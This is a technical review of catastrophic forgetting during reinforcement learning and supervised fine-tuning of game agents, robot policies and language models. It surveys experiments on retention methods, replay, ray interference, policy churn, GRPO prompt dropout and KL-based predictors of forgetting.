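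For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers deliberately created a state coverage gap by pre-training an agent only on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuning it on the whole game from Room 1. They periodically placed the agent in Room 7 and checked whether it could collect something or leave by a new exit. Under plain fine-tuning, its success rate there dropped considerably. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 by itself, but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning or EWC, success in Room 7 stayed close to that of the pre-trained policy. The overall scores of plain fine-tuning and behavioural cloning also diverged from around 20 million steps, when a preserved skill for Room 7 would first help. Behavioural cloning ended with the higher score and reached a wider variety of rooms. EWC learned faster than plain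 fine-tuning but levelled off at a lower score.

RoboticSequence, the third test, requires a simulated robot arm to complete four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The old policy had reached 100% success on the last two jobs but had never trained on the first two. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from random weights. With behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts, followed by episodic memory and then EWC. The network received the number of the current job and had a separate output layer for each one, so the forgetting must have come from changes in the layers that all four jobs shared.

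The policy lost some parts of the old skill before others. After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, it still gave high probability to some of the correct actions for pushing an object around a wall, but its success rate had already fallen to zero. By 500,000 steps, the correct actions had become unlikely along every recorded path. When the policy later relearned the task, it used a different method.

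### Whether forgetting was the cause

The RoboticSequence result is strong evidence of forgetting because the cloning penalty applied only to situations from the last two jobs. It gave the arm no information about hammering, and it left the reward, the algorithm and the network unchanged. If the network had been too small for four jobs, or the early jobs had been too hard to learn, preserving the late ones would not have raised success to 80%. The penalty normally drew on a buffer of 10,000 samples, but 100 were enough for good performance, although the old skills dipped further at first with the smaller buffer.

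Changing the order of the jobs provides a control. When the two familiar jobs came first, the arm practised them from the beginning, and plain fine-tuning matched or slightly outperformed the retention methods. Pre-training therefore failed to help only when the arm had to learn something else first.

Plain fine-tuning kept less of the benefit of pre-training when more unfamiliar tasks came before the familiar ones. Wołczyk and colleagues scored this benefit on a scale where 0 means the agent learns a task no faster than a new network and 1 means full success throughout. With one unfamiliar task first, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 for pushing around a wall and 0.28 for pulling out the peg. With four, it scored about 0 and 0.03. The scores for EWC also fell, from 0.88 to 0.62 and from 0.77 to 0.46, but those for behavioural cloning stayed above 0.9 in every case. Network size had no consistent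 effect.

The researchers also built a sequence in which the first two jobs were copies of the last two, with every observation shifted by a constant. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, a shift of 0.1 caused some, and a shift of 1 or more erased the old skill. Unlike the two journeys in AppleRetrieval, a job and its copy require the same responses, so when the shift is small, practicing one also practices the other.

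The NetHack score is weaker evidence about the cause, even though the improvement is larger. Kickstarting restrains the policy in whatever states the agent visits, so it also keeps individual updates small and steers exploration towards sensible actions. Either effect could raise the score without preventing any forgetting. The tests from saved games show that the late skills declined, but not how much of the difference between 647 and 10,588 this decline explains.

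### The earlier Minecraft result

Two years before this work, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, had run into the same problem while training an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. The agent has to obtain a long chain of items, starting with logs, planks, sticks and a crafting table, and it earned a reward for each. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video, refined it on videos of the early game, and then fine-tuned it with rewards over roughly 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. They worried that the agent would lose skills such as smelting iron before it had obtained the materials to use them. They therefore added the penalty

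ρ KL(π* ‖ π)

measured on the agent's current experience, which makes it a form of kickstarting. They set ρ to 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 training rounds, so it ended near 0.03. With a high fixed ρ, the agent could not optimise the reward properly, and with a low one it forgot. A decaying ρ protects the old skills early on and still lets the agent depart from them later.

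With the penalty, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without it, progress stopped after 100,000 episodes. That agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which the policy could already obtain before any reward training. Baker and colleagues think it probably lost the skills it needed next, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it practised chopping wood.

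The pattern fits an imperfect cloning gap, but the experiment does not isolate forgetting. Baker and colleagues ran each version once and did not test the agent directly on the later skills. The penalty also replaced the usual bonus for random exploration and allowed larger updates. At the standard learning rate, the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs, so the researchers tried five rates and reported the best, about a seventh of the standard one. Even at that rate, the agent plateaued at four items. In a separate Minecraft project, *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), a similar penalty still mattered when the researchers froze most of the weights and trained only small added modules.

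### What later work on robots has changed

Wołczyk and colleagues protected only the policy. Many agents also have a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's updates. Later work found that the critic can fail first. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) pre-trained agents on a fixed dataset, discarded it, and continued training on new experience. On a simulated kitchen task, two standard algorithms immediately dropped to nearly 0% success and never recovered. The critic's error stayed small on the new experience but grew on the old data.

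The collapse starts because these algorithms, by design, give low value estimates to actions missing from the dataset. The agent's first new attempts include such actions. The critic uses its low estimates for them to compute new targets, which also lowers its estimates for the actions leading up to them. By the time the estimates recover, the policy has changed. Zhou and colleagues call a temporary drop "unlearning" and reserve "forgetting" for damage from which the agent can hardly recover.

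Continued training on the old data prevented the collapse but slowed later learning. Zhou and colleagues instead let the frozen old policy act for the first 5,000 steps and started updating only after that, so the critic began with experience that resembled both the old data and the new task. Their agents learned faster than agents that kept the old data. This suggests that, in an imperfect cloning gap, some of the apparent forgetting may begin with a critic that misestimates the skill's value.

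*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the policy matters too. Its agents have one network that proposes actions and a critic that helps choose among them. During pre-training, the proposing network learns to imitate the dataset. Many algorithms continue this imitation during fine-tuning, but once the dataset is gone, the network imitates only the agent's own recent actions. On a task with two cubes, agents that continued imitating ended with a success rate of 0.40, while those whose proposing network was frozen from the start of fine-tuning reached 0.85. On a task in which a four-legged robot plays football, the rates were 0.19 and 0.71. Making the imitation loss ten times stronger or weaker did not prevent the collapse.

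Behavioural cloning protected the robot arm's skills in RoboticSequence but erased the skills of these robots because the data differed. Wołczyk and colleagues stored situations from pre-training along with the old policy's responses to them, whereas the imitation loss in the newer experiments used only data from what the agent was doing at the time. Freezing works only if the frozen network can represent several different good actions for the same situation. When Islam and colleagues used a simpler network that could represent only one cluster of actions, performance collapsed with or without imitation.

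The 2024 experiments did not cover models with over a billion parameters or methods that train only a few added weights. Robot researchers now commonly combine the two by training a small adapter on a frozen vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) did this with OpenVLA in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. A policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in 82% of trials in familiar scenes and 62% in altered ones. After a million steps of further reward training with no retention method, it reached 87% and 69%. It improved slowly, but it did not collapse as the NetHack agent had. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) also found little forgetting when similar models learned several tasks in sequence.

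Poyarkov and colleagues also trained new adapters with a penalty for departing from the demonstration-trained policy. After a million steps, these reached 93% and 77%, about the same as plain reward training after two million. The new adapters did not start from the demonstration-trained policy, so they had none of its skills to forget and instead learned them through the penalty. The result shows that an old policy can help train a new one, but not how much protection against forgetting such models need. Some of the runs used only one or two random seeds.

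### When the old policy is poor

A retention method preserves an old policy's mistakes along with its skills. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that such a method can therefore stop a weak policy from improving, and that in some tasks it is hard to tell which parts of the old policy should be preserved. Even in NetHack, some of the old policy's behaviors were better forgotten, and none of their methods could remove these while preserving the Sokoban skill.

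In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule for whether fine-tuning should preserve the old policy or the data it was trained on. The rule is to preserve whichever has the higher average reward. Across 63 combinations of task, dataset and pre-training algorithm, it predicted the better choice in 45 and the worse one in 3. The old policy was clearly better than its data in 32 combinations, and methods that preserved the policy beat methods that preserved the data in 24 of these and lost in 2. In another 23 combinations the old policy was clearly worse, and the policy-preserving methods won once and lost 19 times. Replaying the old data works better in such cases because the data can contain good behaviour that the policy failed to learn.

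An agent can keep the range of actions its old policy proposes while changing which of them it takes. The rule omits this option because it considers only keeping or giving up the whole policy. Islam and colleagues pre-trained agents on deliberately poor data, then froze the network that proposed actions. The agents still improved beyond their starting level because the critic kept learning and selected the better proposals.

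## Forgetting within a single task

The agents in the last section lost old skills after someone gave them a new task. A policy can also forget when the task stays the same, because its own progress changes the data it learns from. A game-playing agent that masters the first room spends more time in the second, and a language model that always answers a prompt correctly can stop learning from that prompt. Later updates then come from a different mix of situations than earlier ones.

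### The Memento experiment

Fedus and colleagues provided early evidence of this in 2020 with the agent that got stuck at 6,600 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent was a version of Rainbow, a standard Atari agent, with an extra reward for exploring.

The researchers copied the network and started every episode of the copy at the point where the original had got stuck, so the copy trained only on what came next. This copy, which they called the Memento agent, reliably got past that point and reached a best score of 14,500. The two agents shared no weights, so nothing the copy learned about the later rooms could damage the original's skill in the earlier ones. An agent of the same design with new random weights also got past the point, so the progress did not depend on what the original had learned.

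To repeat the test across the Atari games, the researchers found sticking points automatically by taking a recorded game from the original agent's replay buffer and picking the earliest moment at which the agent had its highest score. Starting from there, a Memento version of plain Rainbow beat the original in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. For DQN, the simpler agent on which Rainbow builds, the median gain was 17%. Some of the chosen moments were positions the agent could not escape. With several starting points per game, more games improved, but the median gain fell to 11.9%, which the researchers attributed to the greater difficulty of learning from varied starts.

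The copy also had extra training time and a second set of network weights, either of which might explain its gains. But training the original Rainbow for 400 million frames instead of 200 million raised the median score by only 3.3%, which the Memento agent matched within 5 million frames. Doubling the network's capacity gave a median gain of 7.4% according to the paper's main text, but none according to a caption in the appendix. Both figures are well below 25%, although 7.4% is not far from the 11.9% that the Memento agents gained with several starting points.

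Even with these controls, the Memento agent starts every episode at the frontier, whereas the original has to survive the whole game up to that point before it can practise there. Separate weights and concentrated practice could each raise the score, and the experiment changes both at once.

### How training on one part of a game affects the others

A more direct test of interference is to train on one part of a game and measure the effect on the rest. Fedus and colleagues divided games into segments by score, so that a new segment begins whenever the score changes. In each segment they measured the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and the value suggested by what happens next:

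δ = r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Q_old is an older copy of the network. Suppose the network gives a jump a value of 5, and the jump earns 1 point and leads to a situation whose best action has a value of 3. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, so the error is −1.3. The researchers kept the older copy fixed while they measured, so the targets could not change and any increase in the error came from the new weights.

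Each entry of a matrix records the relative change in error in segment j after training on segment i. In *Pong*, training on one segment reduced the errors in nearly all the others. The same was mostly true in *Qbert*, except that the opening segment consistently got worse. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the comparison covered the first five segments, which include milestones such as collecting the first key and leaving the first room. Training on any one of them increased the errors in the other four. The effects in *Breakout* were unpredictable, but training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse. Equal training steps on either of two segments should at first raise the other's error by the same amount, but that rise may look larger in relative terms in an early segment, where the network has already made the error small.

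The matrices fit the Memento results. The copy made no significant progress in *Pong* and *Qbert*, where segments mostly help each other, but made progress in the other two games. However, this compares only four games, and a larger error does not always mean a worse policy. If a network overestimates the value of every action in a room by 10, the agent still picks the right one.

### Why the replay buffer did not help

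The replay buffer did not reliably keep the earlier rooms in the training data as it should have, because Rainbow favours experiences with large prediction errors and so seldom returns to a room whose values it has already learned. Fedus and colleagues recorded how often training in *Montezuma's Revenge* drew on each of the first five segments. At first nearly all the draws came from the first segment, the only one the agent had seen. Later they covered all five segments, and then almost only the last one. After longer training they swung back and forth. The agent was thus training on the segments nearly in sequence, even though the buffer still held older experience.

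Sampling uniformly from the replay buffer does not fully solve the problem. DQN does this, and its Memento copy still gained 17%. An agent stuck at the frontier fills its buffer with frames from there. Fedus and colleagues think this feedback between behaviour and data is probably why replay failed here even though shuffling works well in supervised learning, but they did not test this explanation separately.

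### Ray interference

A year earlier, *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had explained how such feedback can stall learning. Its smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is right in one situation and action 2 in the other. The policy has a separate weight for each situation and a shared weight that favours action 1 in both. Because of the shared weight, the cosine between the gradients for the two situations is always −0.5.

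Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, and write u for J(1 − J). If the agent trains equally on both situations with on-policy reinforcement learning, the probabilities change at the rates

dJ₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

dJ₂/dt = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

The squared term comes from practice in the situation itself, and the other term is interference. The value of u is small when the policy almost always succeeds, because little is left to learn, and when it almost always fails, because the agent rarely earns a reward to learn from.

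If J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5, then u₁ = 0.09 and u₂ = 0.25, so J₂ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₁ falls at 0.006. The weaker skill gets worse even though the agent sees both situations equally often. It starts to recover only when the agent has nearly mastered the stronger skill and u₂ drops below 2u₁. If J₁ has fallen to 0.05 by then, it grows at a rate of at most 0.0045, about 28 times slower than a skill at 0.5 would without interference. The agent's overall score barely changes during this time.

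Supervised learning gives the agent the right action every time, so a weak skill gets a strong signal. The gradients conflict just as much, but from the same starting point J₁ rises at 0.12 and J₂ at 0.025, and the weaker skill catches up. In simulations, the long plateaus also disappeared when each situation had its own network, or when the agent gathered its data by acting at random. Interference and self-generated data therefore cause the stall together. With eight situations, a typical run learned about three and then picked up the rest one at a time, with plateaus that grew exponentially longer.

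Schaul and colleagues conjectured that games with many rooms, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, would suffer from this problem, and experiments by Fedus and colleagues support the conjecture. The small example treats all situations as equally accessible, but in the game, an agent that performs poorly in a late room also visits it less often, which should make the stall worse.

### Policy churn

A changed response is not always a sign of forgetting. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared Atari agents just before and after a single update. The preferred action changed in about 9% of situations for a version of DQN and about 6% for a larger agent called R2D2. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of situations, and the median guess was 1,000. At the measured rate, an agent that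 makes 10 million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in an average situation.

Most of these changes do little harm. In *Pong*, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations after the agent had stopped improving. Often several actions lead to the same result, for example when a character is falling and the controls have no effect. Churn can also be useful because it makes the agent try different actions. In many games, agents still learned well without taking deliberately random actions.

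Unlike ray interference, churn does not depend on the agent's progress. Churn stayed high when Schaul and colleagues fixed the distribution of the training data, and dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They attribute it to noisy updates in a network where every update can affect the output in every situation. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that changes in the value estimates cause changes in the policy, and vice versa.

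An agent that walks into the skull after one update may therefore jump over it after the next. To show that the agent has forgotten something, a researcher needs to test it at several points in training, or run several attempts at each point.

### Prompts that stop giving a signal

A version of the same problem occurs in language models, even when training draws prompts at random from a fixed list. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studies it in models trained with GRPO, a common on-policy reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model answers each prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average.

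Suppose a model answers a prompt eight times and gets six answers right, with a reward of 1 for each. The average is 0.75, so every right answer has an advantage of 0.25 and every wrong one has −0.75. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. For a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

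This is 99% at a success rate of 0.5, 34% at 0.95, and 8% at either 0.99 or 0.01. As the policy improves, mastered prompts therefore drop out of the effective training data, and others enter as the model starts to solve them occasionally. Updates for these other prompts keep changing the weights that the mastered ones depend on.

If the success rate on a mastered prompt slips, mixed groups reappear and training can correct the error, but only when the prompt comes up again, which never happens in a run that goes through the data once. If the success rate drops almost to zero, the training signal disappears again. Shen and colleagues call the result endogenous forgetting, a loss of earlier abilities that occurs because the learning algorithm itself shifts the effective training data while the dataset stays the same. The answers also shift, because the policy writes different solutions to the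 same prompt as it changes.

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) looked for ray interference in models of this kind. The inner-product rule for interference applies here too, with each step multiplied by the advantage of the training answer. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As training went on, the updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct answers that the original model had given to other problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell below the original model's after about 300 steps. This fall is stronger evidence of forgetting than the lowered probabilities, because a model can become less likely to write one correct answer simply by becoming more likely to write another.

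### Separating lasting loss from fluctuation

Researchers write the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts as pass@k. If m is the probability that a single answer is right,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − m)^k

For one prompt, pass@1 is m. A prompt with m = 0.05 has a pass@64 of 96%, so pass@k with a large k measures whether the model can still solve a problem at all rather than how reliably it solves it.

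An average pass@1 can rise while the model gets worse at many individual prompts. Shen and colleagues therefore follow each prompt across checkpoints and split the change in two:

- attained gain: the best success rate so far minus the initial one
- unrecovered loss: the best success rate so far minus the current one

The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. Total variation adds up the sizes of all changes between consecutive checkpoints.

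Suppose a prompt's success rate is 0.2 at the start of training, 0.9 halfway through and 0.4 at the end. Its attained gain is 0.7 and its unrecovered loss is 0.5, for a net improvement of 0.2. Its total variation is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, which means the success rate must have reversed, because one that only rises or only falls has a total variation of at most 1. A prompt that went straight from 0.2 to 0.4 would have the same net improvement but no unrecovered loss. If the first prompt's success rate later returned to 0.9, its unrecovered loss would fall to zero, but its total variation would grow to 1.7. The drop from 0.9 to 0.4 barely changes pass@8, which is still 98% at the end.

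Measurement noise can look like forgetting. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a prompt's success rate will seem to have declined from its best even if it is constant. Shen and colleagues describe a correction that splits the sampled answers in half, using one half to pick the best checkpoint and the other to score it. The estimated decline is then, if anything, too low.

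Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints during training and checked only one answer per question at each. They defined temporal forgetting as answering a question correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the final one. It affected 6.4% to 56.1% of the questions in a benchmark, depending on the model, training method and test. The abstract describes these percentages as shares of the final errors, but by the paper's definition they are shares of all questions. The abstract of the published version, by Li and colleagues (2026), reports an average of more than 20%, again as a share of the final errors.

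The highest temporal forgetting scores come from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question. A model that guessed at random at each of the eight checkpoints would have a 65% chance, on any given question, of being right at least once and wrong at the end. The model that scored 56.1% answered 25.3% of GPQA questions correctly after training, about what guessing achieves, so much of its forgetting score may reflect lucky guesses. On MATH-500, where models have to write out their own answers, temporal forgetting ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%.

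Better evidence comes from giving the last checkpoint many attempts. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, either all from the last checkpoint or in rotation from all eight checkpoints. Rotation raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points. Luck on a single answer cannot explain the difference, since the last checkpoint also had 64 attempts. Earlier checkpoints were more likely than the last one to find some solutions.

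### The same answers in two orders

Shen and colleagues tested whether the changing data alone can cause forgetting by removing reinforcement learning from the experiment. They recorded the successful answers that a model produced in mixed groups during a GRPO run. They then trained two copies of the starting model on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. Both copies made a single pass through the data with the same settings.

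The tasks were logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, competition mathematics, and short programming problems. In the table, each cell gives the result for the original order and then for the shuffled order, measured on test prompts in percentage points:

| Task and model | Unrecovered loss | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 7.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
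| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 / 3.6 | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 7.3 / 4.4 | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 / 2.9 | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 12.4 / 4.3 | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 / 2.8 | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 |

The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six cases. For Llama on coding, the loss was nearly three times as large. Both versions of this model fitted the current batch about equally well, but with the original order, the fit to answers it had already trained on stopped improving and then slowly got worse.

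The original order did, however, produce a higher attained gain than shuffling in every case. On the logic puzzles and on coding with Qwen2.5, this outweighed the extra forgetting and gave the better final pass@1. One plausible reason for the higher gain is that the later answers come from a stronger policy and concern harder prompts, so the order works like a curriculum.

The forgetting cannot be explained entirely by mastered prompts dropping out of training. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answers from all-correct groups included, and the results hardly changed. For Llama on coding, the losses were 12.5 and 4.1 points. The order still matters when those prompts stay in, perhaps because the policy's solutions change over time.

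### Replaying successful answers

Answers cannot be shuffled in a real training run before the model has written them, but old answers can be replayed. When Shen and colleagues added replay to the six supervised runs in the original order, the unrecovered loss fell in all of them. The improvement was sometimes small, as with Llama on coding, where replay removed 2.0 of the 8.1 points of extra loss. Final pass@1 fell in three of the six runs.

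They then added replay to actual reinforcement learning. At each step, the model trains on its new answers as usual and also learns to reproduce some stored correct answers, with a weight of 0.1 on the second part. The program more often picks prompts on which the model has recently done poorly. A prompt with two correct answers out of eight has a priority of 0.75, against 0.125 for a prompt with seven, so the program picks it six times as often. After each replay, a prompt's priority drops to zero and gradually recovers, so the program doesn't keep picking the same few prompts.

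Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight combinations of task and model, and raised pass@64 in all eight. The loss fell most for Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the study, on mathematics, from 17.5 to 4.5 points, and the model's pass@1 rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Its attained gain was lower with replay, at 22.1 points instead of 28.2, so its pass@1 rose because it kept more of what it learned. Pass@1 fell only for Llama on coding, by 0.9 points. On mathematics and coding, pass@64 stayed slightly below that of the untrained model even with replay. Training ran for the same number of steps with and without replay, but each step with replay also processed hundreds or thousands of stored answers, so some of the benefit may come from the additional training.

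The exception to the lower loss was a puzzle in which letters stand for digits in a sum. Standard training reached a pass@1 of 31.8% and stopped improving within about 150 steps, while training with replay reached 58.6%. The standard run had an unrecovered loss of only 0.2 points, but even small losses matter here because the starting model solved these puzzles only 0.4% of the time. If the success rate on a prompt falls from 0.01 to zero, the unrecovered loss increases by just 0.01, but the model may never again produce a correct answer to learn from. In the standard run, the share of training prompts with mixed groups fell rapidly to zero.

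Two other remedies were less effective. One was a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It protects what the model could do before training but not what it learned during training, and on mathematics it left more unrecovered loss than replay did. The other computed the advantage from a prompt's past rewards instead of its current group. A group of eight wrong answers then still gives a signal if the model previously solved the prompt, but that signal only discourages the wrong answers and doesn't indicate the right one. On coding, this method raised pass@1 but left much more unrecovered loss than replay.

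Most of these measurements use test prompts, which the models never saw in training. On the training prompts themselves, Shen and colleagues found growing unrecovered loss on mathematics but little on coding.

### Reviewing mastered prompts

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, also found forgetting on training prompts. They call a prompt mastered when all of the model's sampled answers are correct. Of 1,275 later reviews of mastered prompts, 269 (21%) included both correct and wrong answers. A program that retires mastered prompts would miss these losses unless someone scored the prompts again.

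The researchers also tested whether the timing of review matters. Starting from one checkpoint, they had the model practise the same mastered prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 more training steps. The longer the delay, the further delayed review fell behind immediate review in the share of prompts answered correctly in all 16 attempts.

ReMind puts some mastered prompts in a queue. At every fifth step, a tenth of the batch comes from the queue, which amounts to about 2% of all training prompts. A prompt leaves the queue if the model again answers it perfectly, and otherwise goes back to the end of the queue. With an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, ReMind raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06. With or without ReMind, the model solved about 500 validation problems at some point in training, but ReMind reduced the number it no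 longer solved from about 190 to about 155.

The queue accounts for only part of the improvement. Reviewing random earlier prompts, mastered or not, achieved about 70% of the gain, raising the average to 62.92. A second pass through the data without review scored lower than a single pass with review.

ReMind has the model write new answers, whereas Shen and colleagues replay stored ones. New answers show whether the model has forgotten a prompt, but if they are all wrong, they give no training signal, so the review cannot repair the forgetting. Replaying a stored answer still can in that case. Early review works better, perhaps partly because it reaches a prompt while the model still gets some answers right. Even so, at a later checkpoint the model no longer gave perfect answers to 11.5% of the prompts that had passed a review by step 200, compared with 15.3% of the same prompts under standard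 training.

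## What fine-tuning removes from language models and robot policies

Shen and colleagues found that language models forget prompts that are still on their training list. Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the list never covered. For example, training a model on chemistry questions may make it worse at writing code. How much the model loses depends heavily on whether it learns from fixed example answers or from rewards for its own answers, and researchers disagree about why.

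### The price of a new skill

A model that has learned less of a new task has often forgotten less too, so simply comparing two fine-tuned models can be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate, and plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on old ones. The best models from each method form a curve that shows how much accuracy on old tasks is lost for a given accuracy on the new one.

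The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can. They tested the language model's old skills on six benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, instruction following and programming, and the robot model's old skills on opening and closing drawers. For mathematics and chemistry, stronger language models wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Reward training used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

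Accuracy on the old benchmarks hardly changed as reward training improved the new skill, but it fell with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, the models kept some of their old ability at first, then lost it quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task.

### Distance from the old policy

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that a single quantity predicts the loss under both methods. With π₀ for the policy before fine-tuning and π for the policy after it, the quantity is

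E[KL(π₀(y | x) ‖ π(y | x))], averaged over prompts x from the *new* task.

A developer can compute this without any data from the old tasks, which for a large language model are too numerous to list.

Testing the claim takes hundreds of training runs, so the experiments used a small version of the problem called ParityMNIST. A network looks at a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, a task of sorting pictures of clothing, and then trained on the digits alone. Forgetting was measured as the drop in its accuracy on clothing.

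One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. All these labels are correct, yet the two versions gave different trade-offs between the old skill and the new one. When the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence instead, the supervised and reward-trained runs all fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models the R² was 0.71, and the researchers attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates.

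Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the small network. The size of the weight changes had an R² of at most 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activity had at most 0.55. The KL divergence in the opposite direction reached 0.93, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two directions.

Longer or more aggressive training could raise both the divergence and the forgetting without one causing the other. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers chose the labels themselves. They computed an "oracle" labelling that is always correct and stays as close as possible to the old policy. It removes the wrong labels and scales up the right ones in proportion. Say the old policy, shown a 4, gives probability 0.4 to the label 4, 0.1 each to 0, 2, 6 and 8, and 0.2 to the odd labels together. The oracle gives 0.5 to the label 4 and 0.125 to each of the other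 even labels. The divergence KL(new ‖ old) is then ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. A policy that always answers 0 is just as correct, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. (The example uses this direction because the other one is infinite for any policy that completely rules out an answer the old policy sometimes gave.)

A network trained on the oracle labels with ordinary supervised learning forgot less than one trained by reward. How much a network forgets under supervised learning depends on which of the many correct answers the examples contain.

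Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large change on the new task should damage old skills. They found that training steps with a larger KL change tended to point more in the direction that raises the loss on clothing. The inner-product rule implies that such steps do more harm, but it does not explain why steps with a larger KL change tend to point that way.

### Why reward training makes smaller changes

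Reward training only reweights answers that the policy already gives. If the policy samples labels for the picture of a 4 and keeps the correct ones, half of the kept labels will be 4 and an eighth will be 0, as in the oracle labelling. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating such updates leads to the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among all policies that always succeed. Neural networks do not generally satisfy these conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but does not guarantee that a particular model will reach that policy.

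Reward training also pushes down wrong answers. To find out which difference from supervised fine-tuning matters, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Model's own answers | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Learns from right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | Supervised fine-tuning |

The two methods that used the model's own answers had similar trade-offs and forgot less than the other two. Penalising wrong answers made little difference.

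However, training a model on its own answers does not guarantee a small change in its policy. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses on-policy self-distillation, in which a version of the model acts as the teacher and the model learns from its own answers. If the teacher favours some correct answers over others, the policy moves further from its old version than an equally successful policy that keeps the correct answers in their old proportions. The paper predicts that this causes more forgetting, but only by assuming that forgetting increases with the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

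Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, tried to get the benefit of training on a model's own answers without using rewards. They ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning and saved ten checkpoints. They then restarted from the original model and trained it mostly on answers written by those checkpoints, using the original example answers for a quarter of the targets. The resulting model forgot less than one trained with standard supervised fine-tuning, but models trained with rewards retained the most.

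One study attributes much of the forgetting to a growing mismatch between a changing policy and fixed answers, but its own figures support this only in part. Over 5,000 steps of training on competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 48.1% to 62.4%, while its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. The study measured mismatch by the loss on unseen mathematics problems, which began to rise only after step 1,000, when science accuracy had already fallen by 14.6 of the 21.7 points.

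### How correct examples can lead to wrong answers

Training a model only on correct answers can make it answer incorrectly. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, using a model simple enough for exact proofs. The model chooses between two answers, such as yes and no, and can phrase each in several ways. The teacher always gives the right answer but prefers certain phrasings. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model both the answer and the phrasing, but the reward depends only on the answer.

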